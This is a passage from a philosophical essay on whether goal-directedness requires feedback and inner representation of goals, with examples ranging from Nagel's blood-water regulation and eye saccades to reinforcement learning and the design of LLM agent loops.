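Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, worked out the most detailed version of the view in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in lectures in 1977. As Bedau summarises in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Nagel calls a system's behaviour plastic if the system can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different starting positions, and persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust its behaviour when something threatens to keep it from the goal.

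Nagel's main example was the proportion of water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If somebody drank a litre of water and nothing else changed, the proportion would rise and stay too high. Nagel called such a change a primary variation. The system is directed at 90 per cent because, when a primary variation occurs, the other parts change to restore that proportion. The more primary variations a system can make up for, the more goal-directed it is.

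But the ball in the bowl passes this test too, and so does a pendulum that swings back to its lowest point after a gust of wind. Nagel did not want to call either goal-directed, because almost any process that settles into an equilibrium would then qualify. He therefore added that the variables involved must be independent, or "orthogonal". At any given moment, each must be able to take any value, within limits, whatever the values of the others.

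The table for the snake illustrates his point. Every square in it is physically possible, since a snake could strike left at a frog on the right. In a similar table for the ball, only the diagonal squares would be physically possible, because the ball's distance up the side fixes how strongly it tends to roll back. A ball 5 centimetres up cannot have the restoring force of a ball 2 centimetres up. A pendulum's displacement likewise fixes the force that returns it.

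Bedau considers several readings of the requirement and finds that none works. If it means only that at least two independent variables govern the system, a pendulum meets it when its bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. If it means that two independent forces must restore the system, a pendulum with a magnet under its steel bob meets it. Nobody thinks that the rubber band or the magnet gives the pendulum a goal. Requiring the two restoring forces to work in coordination rules out the magnet, but it also rules out Nagel's own example, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.

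In requiring the disturbance and the response to be independent, Nagel set aside any dependence that the system's own arrangement creates. Otherwise, on the most natural reading, the requirement would exclude a working thermostat, because the heater's power follows the cold. Nagel's example was the governor on James Watt's steam engine, whose arms spread as the engine speeds up and cut the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The link between them therefore comes from how the machine is put together, not from a law of nature.

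Bedau replies that one can take a bowl apart too. If somebody smashes it, nothing balances a push on the ball, so that balance also depended on an arrangement. A defender of Nagel could object that smashing the bowl removes the response, whereas unhitching the governor leaves both variables in place and free to vary. But if the bowl were made of soft clay, a potter could remould it to give a ball 5 centimetres from the centre any restoring force from zero upwards. Distance and force would then be as independent as engine speed and spread.

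So Nagel's requirement excludes the ball only if we treat the shape of the bowl as fixed and the connection to the governor as something that could have been different. The requirement doesn't determine which to treat as fixed. The obvious reason to treat them differently is that the governor is there to control the engine and the bowl isn't there to control the ball, but the requirement was supposed to establish that difference. Suppes (2012) reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel himself accepted that independence is relative to the known laws of nature, and left open whether the line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis.

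Bechhoefer's test for feedback requires a separate part that measures the disturbance and then responds. This requirement can exclude the ball without circularity. Tugby regards negative feedback as one mechanism that satisfies Nagel's independence condition. But a defender of the behavioural view who requires a separate measuring part can no longer say that the mechanism doesn't matter.

Others argue that goal-directedness requires something beyond the pattern of behaviour. Bedau thinks it requires value. If a marble in a bowl served as some creature's organ of balance, it would roll exactly as before, but it would belong to a goal-directed system because the creature would benefit. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, require the system itself to be a cause of its reaching the end state, and deny that the marble meets this condition. They admit that philosophers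 dispute what self-causation means, and that some researchers have counted self-propelling drops of oil as agents.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

A defender could instead accept that the ball is goal-directed, but only slightly. Tugby raises this possibility, and it fits Nagel's idea that systems differ in how many disturbances they can handle. A ball taken out of the bowl does not return to it, whereas a homing missile can cope with a much wider range of changes.

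Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, have tried to measure the degree. They count how many of a system's moves take it towards the goal and correct for chance:

persistence = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Here N is the number of moves, G is the number of moves towards the goal, and R is the proportion that would go towards it if the system moved at random. If 52 moves out of 100 go the right way and chance would give half, persistence is (0.52 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.04. The study found about this value for *E. coli* bacteria in a channel with a chemical attractant at one end. In another experiment, a person searched by touch for a hidden source of heat under a metal plate, moving one finger along a grid. Their persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at short and moderate distances.

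Lee and McShea's measure of plasticity compares the length of a path with the starting distance. For each extra unit of starting distance, the bacteria travelled about 1.4 units further, which gives a plasticity of 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The person took about 5.7 extra steps per unit, for a score of 0.18. The person was more persistent but less plastic, although Lee and McShea warn against comparing two such different set-ups. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components.

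These numbers do not support the idea that the ball is only slightly goal-directed. A ball sinking down the side of a bowl of syrup would get a perfect score on both measures, because it would move towards the bottom at every step by the most direct route the bowl allows. Lee and McShea can fairly reply that they designed the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. The researcher also has to choose the goal in advance. To measure the bacteria's plasticity, Lee and McShea drew an arbitrary finishing line across the channel. When they drew it further up the gradient, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.50, though the bacteria were presumably not aiming at either line.

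### Direction by a surrounding field

Separately from these measures, Daniel McShea has a theory of how goal-directed systems work. He proposes that in nearly all of them, a smaller entity moves within a larger "field" that directs it. For a bacterium, the field is the chemical gradient around its food. For a torpedo, it is the sound spreading from a ship. The field accounts for persistence, because an entity that strays is usually still inside the field, which can direct it back. It also accounts for plasticity, because an entity that starts somewhere else is inside the same field. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) derive from this theory an account of agency centred on hierarchical structure and control.

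If direction comes from outside, the entity needs no inner goal. This is quite convincing for *E. coli*, which swims straight for a while, tumbles into a random new direction and swims on. Its runs are longer when the concentration of the attractant is rising, and this bias is enough to bring it up the gradient without any representation of where the food is. But the gradient would not direct a dead bacterium or a grain of sand, because neither has a working mechanism that responds to it. So the theory may do without inner goals, but it still has to include a mechanism inside the entity.

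Human cases fit less well. Lee and McShea say that when a person gropes along a wall for a light switch in the dark, the shape of the wall is the field. But the wall would be the same for someone groping for the door handle, who would carry on after touching the switch while the first person would stop, so the difference between them isn't in the wall.

Their own experiment raises a similar problem. On average, the person could feel the heat only within about four grid units of the source. Further away there was no gradient to follow, but in some runs the person moved to cover unexplored parts of the plate. McShea might say that the experimenter's instructions were part of a larger field. By then, though, the person was relying on a memory of the instructions, which is an inner state. The bacterium and the searcher seem to differ in much the same way as Nicholas Shea's outcome-directed and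 goal-directed systems.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also held that having a goal does not depend on any particular inner machinery. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes a strategy for predicting what something will do by assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to do whatever those beliefs and desires make sensible. People use this strategy when they expect a chess computer to protect its queen, though they know nothing about its program. For Dennett, a system that this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and goals.

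This gives the behavioural view a better answer to the ball in the bowl. Dennett pointed out that one could treat a lectern as a rational being that wants to stay where it is. The prediction that it will stay there would come true, but it adds nothing to what we already know about lecterns. Likewise, saying that the ball wants to be at the bottom adds nothing to knowing that balls roll downhill. But knowing what the cheetah is after lets an observer predict turns, detours and ambushes that would be very hard to work out from its muscles and nerves.

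However, how much the stance adds depends on who is predicting. A being that could calculate the path of every molecule in the cheetah would not need it. Dennett replied that such a being would miss a real pattern, which exists whether or not anybody uses it. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, argue more modestly that in biology, explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones. That is a good reason to use them, but it is weaker evidence that having a goal is nothing more than fitting such an explanation. Something must explain why the short description works so well, and in the cheetah's case the explanation is likely to involve perception and correction.

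### Failed pursuit and rival goals

If a goal is the end that a system reliably reaches, it is hard to see how a system could pursue a goal and keep failing. *Focus*, a post on an online forum, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It would lose consistently to its stronger successor AlphaZero but would still be playing to win. A follower of Dennett can answer that if we treat AlphaGo as a player of limited ability who wants to win, we can predict its moves and not just its results. We can expect it to defend its stones and threaten its opponent's. This seems right, but the observer has to judge the program's goal and its ability together, because a weak player trying to win might make the same moves as a strong player trying to lose by a small margin.

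Tugby gives a more homely case. A baby cries at night and his parents sleep through it. He may have wanted milk, or to play, or a cuddle, but the crying led to none of them. Most people would say that there is a fact about what he wanted, even if nobody will ever know it. If goals consist in patterns of behaviour, it is unclear what could make one answer the true one. (When the goal doesn't exist at all, as with the knights' Grail, the difficulty is worse.)

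The usual reply is to include what the system *would* have done. On this view, the baby wanted milk if milk would have quietened him and a toy would not. Sommerhoff's definition already does this, since it covers a range of possible conditions and not only the actual one. Tugby tests the reply on Israel Scheffler's example of a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. The dog's goal is presumably to get out, because it would leave if somebody opened the door. But suppose it is freezing outside, and the dog would feel the cold air and decide to stay. Then it would not have left, even though its goal while pawing was to get out.

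One could say that the dog would have left if its goal had not changed, but that uses the idea of a goal to explain what a goal is. Restricting the test to ideal conditions has the same defect if "ideal" means conditions that wouldn't change the dog's mind. A defender might do better to rely on many tests, such as whether the dog also digs at the walls or barks when somebody passes, so that no single odd result is decisive. This would probably pick out the right goal in most cases. But Tugby also asks what makes all these claims about the dog true while the door stays shut. Presumably it is something about the dog as it is now, in which case the pattern looks more like evidence of the goal than the goal itself.

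### The 2025 critique of biological agency

Many of these arguments reappear in a recent dispute among biologists over whether calling living things goal-directed explains anything. The description itself isn't really controversial, as Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) observes. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne argue against the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They think complex feedback mechanisms, which evolve by natural selection, explain the same behaviour better.

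Their example is a healing wound. Saying that the organism has the goal of healing doesn't predict when healing will go wrong, such as when a tumour forms. With an account of the signals that start, speed up and stop the growth of new tissue, researchers can at least identify what to investigate. They also reject the idea that simple organisms have agency to a lesser degree than people do. They point out that birds evolved gradually from wingless dinosaurs, but that saying those dinosaurs could fly to a lesser degree would not help anyone.

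They object that persistence and plasticity are not enough, because animals end up dead from all sorts of starting points and despite all sorts of obstacles, yet death is not their goal. The objection is fair against the simplest version of the behavioural view, but Sommerhoff's third clause deals with it. An animal will die eventually whatever it does, so no response is needed to bring death about, and no mismatched response would prevent it.

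Natural selection does help decide between rival goals. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because they mistake the shiny surface for water. Their behaviour alone fits the goal of finding something flat and shiny at least as well as that of finding water. DiFrisco and Gawne can say that the behaviour evolved for finding water, because insects that laid their eggs in water left more offspring. They can therefore say that the insect on the bonnet has failed to reach its goal, which is hard to justify on the behavioural view.

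But their account has limits too. They equate biological goal-directedness with adaptation, which seems too broad, since a polar bear's white fur is an adaptation but doesn't pursue anything. To distinguish the fur from the cheetah's chase, they need feedback mechanisms as well as evolutionary history. They treat human goals unrelated to reproduction, such as winning at a sport, as a second kind that depends on mental representation. A torpedo has feedback but no evolutionary history, so its goal would have to come from its designers or from the way it works.

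In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Philip Ball objects that DiFrisco and Gawne's target is too broad, but he agrees that anyone who claims mechanism and selection can't explain agency needs strong proof. A supporter of the behavioural view need not make that claim. Fulda accepts that physical causes produce every movement the cheetah makes, and holds only that its goal explains why those movements were appropriate. DiFrisco and Gawne's critique weakens the idea that a goal is an extra cause inside an organism more than the idea that it is a pattern in what the organism does. Even so, a biologist who wants to know why the pattern exists will have to study the feedback that produces it and the selection that shaped it.

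## Must feedback act while the behaviour is under way?

Behaviour can be directed at a goal without feedback correcting it to the end. A cheetah can use feedback to follow a swerving gazelle, but when Ana throws a ball of paper at a bin, she cannot correct its path during the half-second it is in the air. She is still aiming at the bin. People who think that goals need feedback usually look for it elsewhere, such as in the swing of Ana's arm before she let go or in the earlier throws from which she learned.

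### Movements that outrun the senses

Ana cannot correct the paper because she can no longer push it. Other movements are ballistic because they are too quick to correct. The standard example is the saccade, the jump that people's eyes make two or three times a second as they read or look around. Orozco, Albert and Shadmehr (2021), in *Adaptive control of movement deceleration during saccades*, measured 15-degree saccades, which sped up for about 20 milliseconds and slowed down for about 50.

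Vision is slow by comparison. Crevecoeur and Kording (2017), in *Saccadic suppression as a perceptual consequence of efficient sensorimotor estimation*, put processing in the retina alone at about 50 milliseconds and assume a total delay of 100 milliseconds in their model of eye control. At that delay, nothing the eye sees during a 70-millisecond saccade can affect that saccade. Even if the delay were only 50 milliseconds, what the eye sees in the first 20 milliseconds could affect only the last 20. Larger saccades last longer, and moving the target during a long one can change the eye's path.

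Arms move more slowly than eyes, so there is more time to correct their movements. Two reviews, *The Multiple Process Model of Goal-Directed Reaching Revisited* (Elliott, Lyons and colleagues, 2016) and *Does the Motor System Need Intermittent Control?* (Loram, van de Kamp and colleagues, 2014), give times for several kinds of correction.

| Event | Milliseconds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whole saccade of 15 degrees | about 70 | Orozco and colleagues |
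| Delay before vision can alter an eye movement | 50–100 | Crevecoeur and Kording |
| Fast, automatic response to a disturbance | 60–120 | Loram and colleagues |
| Early adjustment to a reach | 70–85 | Elliott and colleagues |
| Late correction of a reach by eye | usually 180–200, perhaps as little as 100 | Elliott and colleagues |
| Intentional correction when steering an unsteady object by eye | 180–230 | Loram and colleagues |

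### Guidance by choosing the command

On one account of the toss, a goal guides behaviour by selecting the command, meaning the signals the brain sends to the muscles. Ana could have thrown the paper in many ways. She threw it as she did because the bin was three metres away, and she would have thrown harder if it had been four. On this view, her goal had finished guiding the throw by the time she let go. The same account covers the frog's strike, which was a problem for the 1943 definition of purpose.

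Frankfurt required guidance while the movement is happening. A follower of his could reply that Ana's action is only the swing of her arm, which she can correct until she releases the paper. (Davidson similarly held that people only ever move their bodies and leave the rest to nature.) But this reply works only if the swing is slow enough to correct. If Ana flicks a crumb at Ben with one finger, the whole movement may take less time than any correction listed in the table, yet she is still aiming at Ben.

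Rowland Stout's *Ballistic Action* (2018) approaches the problem through Anscombe's claim that people know what they are doing without observing it. On Stout's reading, acting and knowing involve the same sensitivity, or closely related ones, so acting intentionally is something like exercising one's knowledge of what one is doing. Some cases seem to count against this. Someone painting a wall yellow surely has to look at it to know that it is turning yellow. Davidson describes a man who intentionally makes ten legible carbon copies without knowing that he is succeeding.

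The painter can see a patch of the wrong colour and change the tin. The man making copies is more like Ana, since he presses hard to mark the bottom sheet but can't see it until he has finished. If acting intentionally required sensitivity to the result itself, neither he nor Ana could do what they plainly do on purpose. It would be enough for him to be sensitive to how pressing hard helps make the tenth copy, and for her to be sensitive to how her swing helps her hit the bin. Both can have this sensitivity before any result exists.

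The idea that goals select commands is close to Peacocke's requirement that behaviour vary with the intention, and it has the same weakness. Both also fit the nervous philosopher whose hand shakes harder the further he means to knock the glass, even though nothing in him picks the movement *because* it would send the glass that far. The idea therefore needs an account of how a system can choose a command for the result it would have, before that result occurs.

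### A loop that closes inside the brain

Research on motor control offers such an account. Shepherd (2015), in *Conscious Control over Action*, describes a model on which, at a fairly abstract level, there is broad consensus:

1. A goal goes to an inverse model, which works backwards from the result to a command that should produce it.
2. The command goes to the muscles, and a copy of it goes to a forward model, which predicts what the command will do.
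3. A comparison of the prediction with the goal gives an error, which the inverse model uses to change the command.
4. When the senses report, a second comparison sets their report against the goal, and a third sets it against the prediction. The third comparison makes the forward model more accurate.

Suppose a person wants to move her eyes 15 degrees to the right, and one unit of command normally moves them one degree. The inverse model plans 15 units. Nerve signals vary, and halfway through the movement only 6 units have gone out instead of 7.5. The forward model adds the 7.5 still to come and predicts a movement of 13.5 degrees:

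error = goal − predicted result = 15 − 13.5 = 1.5

The system adds 1.5 units to the rest of the command, and the eyes reach the target before any sensory feedback could have helped.

Now suppose the command is correct but a tired muscle produces only nine-tenths of the usual movement, so the eyes stop at 13.5 degrees. The copy of the command still adds up to 15 units, so the forward model predicts 15 degrees and the calculated error is zero. The inner loop corrects faults in the command, but it doesn't correct later faults unless the forward model already allows for them.

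There is good evidence that saccades have such a loop. According to *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors*, neither vision nor the sense of the eye's position provides feedback during a saccade, yet the brain corrects for variations in the command and for disturbances caused by a blink. Orozco and colleagues mention experiments in which a magnetic pulse to the head disrupted a saccade and the brain corrected the movement before it ended. *Error Correcting Mechanisms during Antisaccades* examined saccades away from a target, which are less accurate than ordinary ones. These saccades were more accurate when the eyes spent longer slowing down, but seeing the target during the movement made no difference. This suggests that a copy of the command guided the corrections.

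Researchers disagree about whether to call this feedback. Shepherd distinguishes two basic kinds of feedback, sensory and predictive. *Learning the Optimal Control of Coordinated Eye and Head Movements* uses the term "internal feedback", and Crevecoeur and Kording think it simplistic to treat saccades as open-loop. But the usual definition of closed-loop control requires a measurement of the result, and the copy carries information about the brain's command rather than the eye's actual movement.

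If the inner loop counts as feedback, the saccade is no longer a counterexample, but the claim that goals need feedback becomes much weaker. Ana would satisfy it if she imagined one throw after another until an imagined ball of paper landed in the bin, and then made that throw. She would have compared predicted results with her goal and used the difference to choose a better throw, as would a catapult crew that did its calculations on paper before firing. Neither needs to sense any result of the actual throw. A thermostat can correct for an unexpected open window, but the inner loop cannot correct even for a tired muscle, so it seems better to class the loop as a sophisticated kind of feedforward. Still, the loop does more than play back a fixed plan, because it repairs a faulty command while the eyes are still moving. The toss is therefore a cleaner counterexample than the saccade.

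The inner loop also depends on sensory feedback in the long run. People who lose their hearing late in life go on speaking normally for some time because, according to Shepherd, they can still predict how they will sound. Without new auditory feedback, though, the forward model would receive no signal that a prediction was wrong.

### Reaching for a target that moves

In 1899 the psychologist Robert Woodworth divided a reach into two phases. The first, "initial adjustment", is a ballistic movement that brings the hand near the target. In the second, "current control", the person uses vision to close the remaining gap.

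Elliott and colleagues keep the second phase but do not treat the first as ballistic. Almost as soon as the hand sets off, the nervous system compares the hand's direction and speed with the expected values and makes small, graded adjustments. Late in the movement, a separate process compares the positions of the hand and target and often adds a second, smaller movement.

People also plan their reaches around the feedback they expect, so the command they choose already takes into account how much correction will be possible later. Their first movement usually stops short of the target, and only about 5 per cent of reaches overshoot, because overshooting takes more time and energy to correct. When people know that they will be able to see, they spend less time preparing and reach top speed sooner, and the earlier peak leaves more of the movement for correction. When they don't know whether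 they will be able to see, they generally prepare as if they will have no vision.

In an experiment that Melvyn Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc reported in 1986, people reached in the dark for a small light and could not see their hands. On some trials the light jumped a few centimetres further away while their eyes were still making the first saccade towards it. Vision is poor during a saccade, so nobody noticed the jump, and people could not guess above chance whether it had happened. They still corrected their reach to the new position, and took no longer than when the light had been there from the start.

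This shows that a movement can change course for the sake of its goal without any new decision. It is weaker evidence that the nervous system measured the *result* of the movement. The experimenters changed the target, not the hand, so the nervous system could have combined new information about the light with only a prediction of where the hand was. Fourneret and Jeannerod's experiment with the biased line is better evidence of such measurement, because people corrected for a change in what their own movement seemed to produce.

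In 1982, John Rothwell and colleagues described a man whom a nerve disease had left with almost no feeling in his limbs, although his muscles were still strong. With his eyes shut, he could still touch his thumb to each finger in turn, draw shapes in the air, and move his thumb accurately over different distances. But his hands were nearly useless in daily life. He couldn't write with a pen, fasten a shirt button or hold a cup in one hand. Unless he watched, he couldn't keep a muscle's pull steady for more than a second or two.

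When this man drew a circle in the air with his eyes shut, he was surely trying to draw a circle, so his case supports the view that a goal can guide movement by selecting commands. It also supports the engineer's view that feedback keeps errors from growing, since errors have little time to grow in a short movement but several minutes to grow while someone holds a cup.

### Correcting only what threatens the goal

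The reaches to the jumping light leave open what the brain compares a movement in progress with. On an older view, the brain turns the goal into a detailed path and then corrects any departure from it. In *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed that the brain instead keeps comparing the situation with the goal itself. Their theory explains why people reliably succeed at a task with movements that are never quite the same twice.

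Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, simulate a task in which two points start 20 centimetres apart and have to stop in the same place, wherever that is. Think of them as two hands that start at 0 and 20 and usually meet at 10. If p and q are the places where the hands will stop, the cost of failure is

(p − q)²

Suppose that on one attempt, chance variations put the hands on course to stop at 13 and 13. Both are 3 centimetres from where they usually stop, but the cost is zero, so the best controller does nothing. On another attempt they are on course for 11 and 9. Each is only 1 centimetre off, but the cost is 4, so the best controller closes the gap. A controller that followed a fixed path to 10 would push both hands back by 3 centimetres on the first attempt. This would waste effort, and because muscles are noisier the harder they pull, it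 might also create a gap between the hands.

To generalise, let V(x) be the lowest expected cost from the present state x to the end of the task. A deviation that leaves V unchanged is harmless. Todorov and Jordan prove that, for small deviations in a wide class of systems, the best controller resists those that raise V and amplifies those that lower it. They call this the minimal intervention principle. Frankfurt's driver follows this principle when he coasts. *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* gives the example of steering a boat, where gusts require stronger corrections in a narrow channel than on the open sea.

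This theory describes the best way to reach a goal, and it doesn't imply that every goal-directed movement uses feedback. Todorov and Jordan list three conditions under which a feedback rule is best: the task allows more than one solution, the starting state and the effects of commands are uncertain, and the movement lasts longer than the shortest delay between sensing and acting. Ana's flick of the crumb is too brief to meet the last condition, so the theory gives no reason to expect feedback there.

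People who point at a line instead of a dot scatter their end points more along the line than across it, as the minimal intervention principle predicts. But this pattern doesn't prove that they use feedback. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* reproduces it in a simulated arm with no sensory feedback. The arm tenses opposing muscles in advance, which makes it stiff enough to resist the deviations that matter to the task. But staying stiff takes a lot of energy and can't make a hand follow a target that has moved, so stiffness can't fully explain how people reach.

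### Throws in quick succession

If a reach is corrected continuously, it differs in kind from a toss. Loram and colleagues doubt that most human control is continuous. They propose that it is intermittent, with the nervous system checking sensory feedback, starting a short stretch of movement that new feedback does not alter, and then checking again.

In one experiment, 13 people used a joystick to make a dot follow a target that jumped twice, at unpredictable moments. When the second jump came soon after the first, people were slow to respond to it, as if they could not start a new correction until they had finished the previous one. This waiting period lasted between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds and was longer when the dot was harder to control. Eight people who followed a target with their heads, moving their whole bodies to do so, showed a similar period of about half a second.

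In another experiment, 11 people used a joystick to balance a dot that was about as unstable as a standing person. They either held the joystick or tapped it gently. Between taps, their hands weren't touching the joystick, so nothing they saw could affect the dot. They could still balance the dot by tapping, and when they were trying to do it well, they settled on about two taps a second.

The tapping experiment shows that people can do this task without continuous correction, but not that they work this way when they can hold the joystick. The slow responses to second jumps are better evidence that people don't correct continuously even then, because a continuous controller would not delay the second response. All these tasks involved following something on a screen, though, and Loram and colleagues accept that faster, continuous loops exist alongside the slow one. The early adjustments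 that Elliott's group describe may come from those faster loops, which can modify a response but not replace it with a different one.

If this is even partly right, the phrase "while the behaviour is under way" has no fixed meaning. Somebody who balances the dot for ten seconds makes about twenty taps. She corrects her behaviour throughout, but each tap is as ballistic as Ana's toss. A defender of feedback can therefore say that the toss, like a tap, is one part of a longer activity, getting the paper into the bin. If Ana misses, she picks up the paper and throws again, a little harder.

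### Correction between attempts

Feedback from one saccade can change later ones. Orozco and colleagues asked people to look at a target 15 degrees away and moved it 5 degrees sideways once their eyes had started moving, so their eyes landed in the wrong place every time. After many trials, people's saccades had shifted by about 3 of the 5 degrees. *Salient Distractors Can Induce Saccade Adaptation* notes that people in similar experiments adapt in this way without ever noticing the target move.

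A single error was enough to change the next saccade. The change appeared only after the eyes had passed their top speed, about 24 milliseconds into the movement, and it corrected only part of the error. A 30-second break removed about 30 per cent of the adjustment to this later part of the movement. These findings fit Masselink and Lappe's (2021) suggestion, in *Visuomotor learning from postdictive motor error*, that prediction helps to control the saccade and the visual feedback that arrives afterwards helps to train the next one.

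Correction between attempts can make a series of ballistic movements very accurate, but it doesn't explain why each movement in the series has a goal. A basketball player who shoots as the final buzzer sounds in the last game of her career has no next attempt to correct, yet she aims that shot at the basket as much as she aimed her first. One could say that she would have adjusted her next shot, but perhaps she would never have picked up a ball again.

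### Feedback in the past

The retiring player did get feedback on thousands of earlier shots. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that the right kind of learning history gives a system goals. Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour is action if an inner state causes it and the system has learned this link because the state indicates something about the environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets is an example. Butlin objects that the theory counts too much behaviour as action. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to output "panda" in response to inner patterns that indicate pandas, but it pursues no goal.

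AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which a trainer supplies the correct output for each input, and the system's output has no effect on the input it gets next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a numerical reward, and its output helps to determine what situation it faces next. To do well, it often has to learn to take actions that bring no immediate reward but lead to situations where it can get more.

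Q-learning, one of Butlin's examples, does this by keeping an estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. After each action it computes

R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

where R is the reward just received, Q(now) is the estimate for the action just taken, Q(next) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. It then moves Q(now) in the direction of the result.

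Suppose a program has to choose between two doors. The left door gives 1 point and ends the game. The right door gives nothing, but leads to a room with a lever that gives 10. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and each update moves an estimate half of the way towards its new target. The first time the program goes right, its estimate for the door stays at zero and its estimate for the lever rises to 5. The second time, the error for the right door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The estimate for the left door can never exceed 1, so from then on the program rates the right door higher because of where it leads.

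For Butlin, a system is an agent only if it came to produce its outputs through learning that is sensitive to their usefulness in this way. On this view, a program that learned by reinforcement remains an agent after its engineers stop it from learning. A second program trained by supervised learning to copy the first is not an agent, even though the two behave identically. A perfect replica of a human adult that came into existence by chance would not be an agent at first either.

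On this account, feedback need not act during the behaviour or after it, as long as it once shaped the system. That would account for the basketball player's case. But repeated practice is not enough for Butlin either. He denies that a program is generally an agent if it only learns which of several levers gives the most reward, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the program faces next. Ana's case is much the same when she practises tosses from the same chair. If she counts as an agent, it must be because she has learned other things, such as that crossing the room puts her within reach of the bin.

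Past feedback also seems to explain the wrong thing. It explains why Ana's inverse model is good enough to turn "into the bin" or "out of the window" into a suitable throw, but not why she is aiming at the bin today rather than the window. That depends on a goal she has now, and her history of learning would be the same either way. Butlin would probably not object, since he says that his account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. In a later article, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model of their environment are capable of something that could reasonably be called acting for reasons. This argument appeals to what the system is doing at the time, as well as how it learned.

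### How fast the world changes

Alex Flint's online post *Feedback is central to agency* gives a different reason for thinking that agents need feedback. A device that has to work in only one environment can follow fixed instructions. For example, a driverless car that always takes the same route on an empty road could follow a stored list of turns. If there are other cars whose positions nobody knows in advance, it has to respond to its sensors. Flint concludes that an agent is a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of its own behaviour, so that it brings about a target state in a wide variety of environments.

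Variety alone doesn't require feedback, though this is a good description of what feedback makes possible. Ana can throw from anywhere in the room, at a bin in any corner, if she looks first, because one look accounts for all the variety that exists before she throws. She would need feedback only for what changes afterwards, such as a colleague picking up the bin, and very little changes in half a second. Flint's car needs feedback because a drive lasts much longer than the other cars stay where they are. How often a system has to check its results depends on how quickly its predictions go out of date.

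Flint also describes planning itself as a feedback loop. A driverless car simulates many possible plans, gradually improves the most promising one, follows it briefly and then plans again. The search through simulated plans resembles Ana's imagined throws, and only the outer loop of driving and replanning involves the road. Flint adds that trees adapt very well without this kind of search, growing new limbs and moving their roots towards water.

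Agents built on large language models also correct themselves at intervals. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes their usual design. The model writes out an action, such as a search or a piece of code. A separate program, the runtime, carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it. Like a person tapping the joystick, the model commits to each action before it receives any result and can make a correction only in the next cycle.

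The "cut" in the title is the boundary between the model and the runtime. In an animal, prediction and control are closely connected at many levels, from spinal reflexes to planning, whereas in these agents everything has to pass through text. Engineers often put the rules for stopping, retrying and remembering in the runtime. The feedback loop therefore includes both the model and the runtime, and the whole system, not the model alone, may be what pursues the goal. A drawback of this design is that small changes to the format of the text can alter how well the system works, but the same boundary makes it easier for people to inspect and restrict what the agent does.

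*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* treats this boundary as independent of how the model learned, so Butlin's question is separate. In 2022 he judged that models trained only to predict the next word were not agents, because their outputs never affected their inputs during training. Running such a model in a loop gives it feedback during use but doesn't change how it was trained. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement on long sequences of actions and results, so his judgement no longer covers many of the agents people use. This training can also move stopping and retrying from the runtime into the model. The assembly might then behave much as before, with the model doing more of the correcting.

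## Must the goal be represented inside the system?

A loop that corrects errors needs something to correct towards. In a thermostat, this is the temperature set on the dial, and the dial's position helps determine how hard the heater works. Other systems regulate very well without anything like a dial, and it is not obvious that even the dial represents a goal.

### What a set point stands for

A goal representation and a measurement fail in different ways. If the room is at 15 degrees, a thermometer reading of 18 is wrong, whereas a dial setting of 20 is unfulfilled. By this simple test, the dial setting counts as a goal representation.

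It is less clear which temperature the dial stands for. The printed numbers are there for the owner, and if the ring they are printed on slipped round by three degrees, the heater would carry on exactly as before. What matters to the heater is the value from which the controller subtracts its reading. But behaviour may not reveal that value. The proportional thermostat with a gain of 9 follows the rule

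u = 9(20 − y)

where u is the heater's command and y the room's temperature. One can rewrite this as

u = 18 + 9(18 − y)

since both come to 180 − 9y. Read the first way, the thermostat aims at 20 and always falls short. Read the second way, it supplies a steady 18 degrees of warmth, aims at 18, and hits its target exactly on an ordinary day. An engineer could build one thermostat of each kind, and they would give the same command at every temperature. Only someone who opened them up could tell which number each one used in its comparison. If a set point is a goal representation, then, it is the mechanism that makes it one.

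### The steam-engine governor

James Watt's governor has weighted arms that spread as the engine speeds up, closing the steam valve through a linkage. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. *Dynamics and Decomposition*, by Bechtel, reports that van Gelder thought representation, computation and working through a cycle of steps usually go together. He argued that Watt's governor has none of them, and that perhaps minds don't either. The angle of the arms correlates with the engine's speed, but many things correlate without representing one another. Equations that relate the angle to the speed explain everything the governor does, and calling the angle a representation adds nothing to them. Van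 Gelder also thought the relation between angle and speed was too intricate for one to represent the other, because they continuously affect each other.

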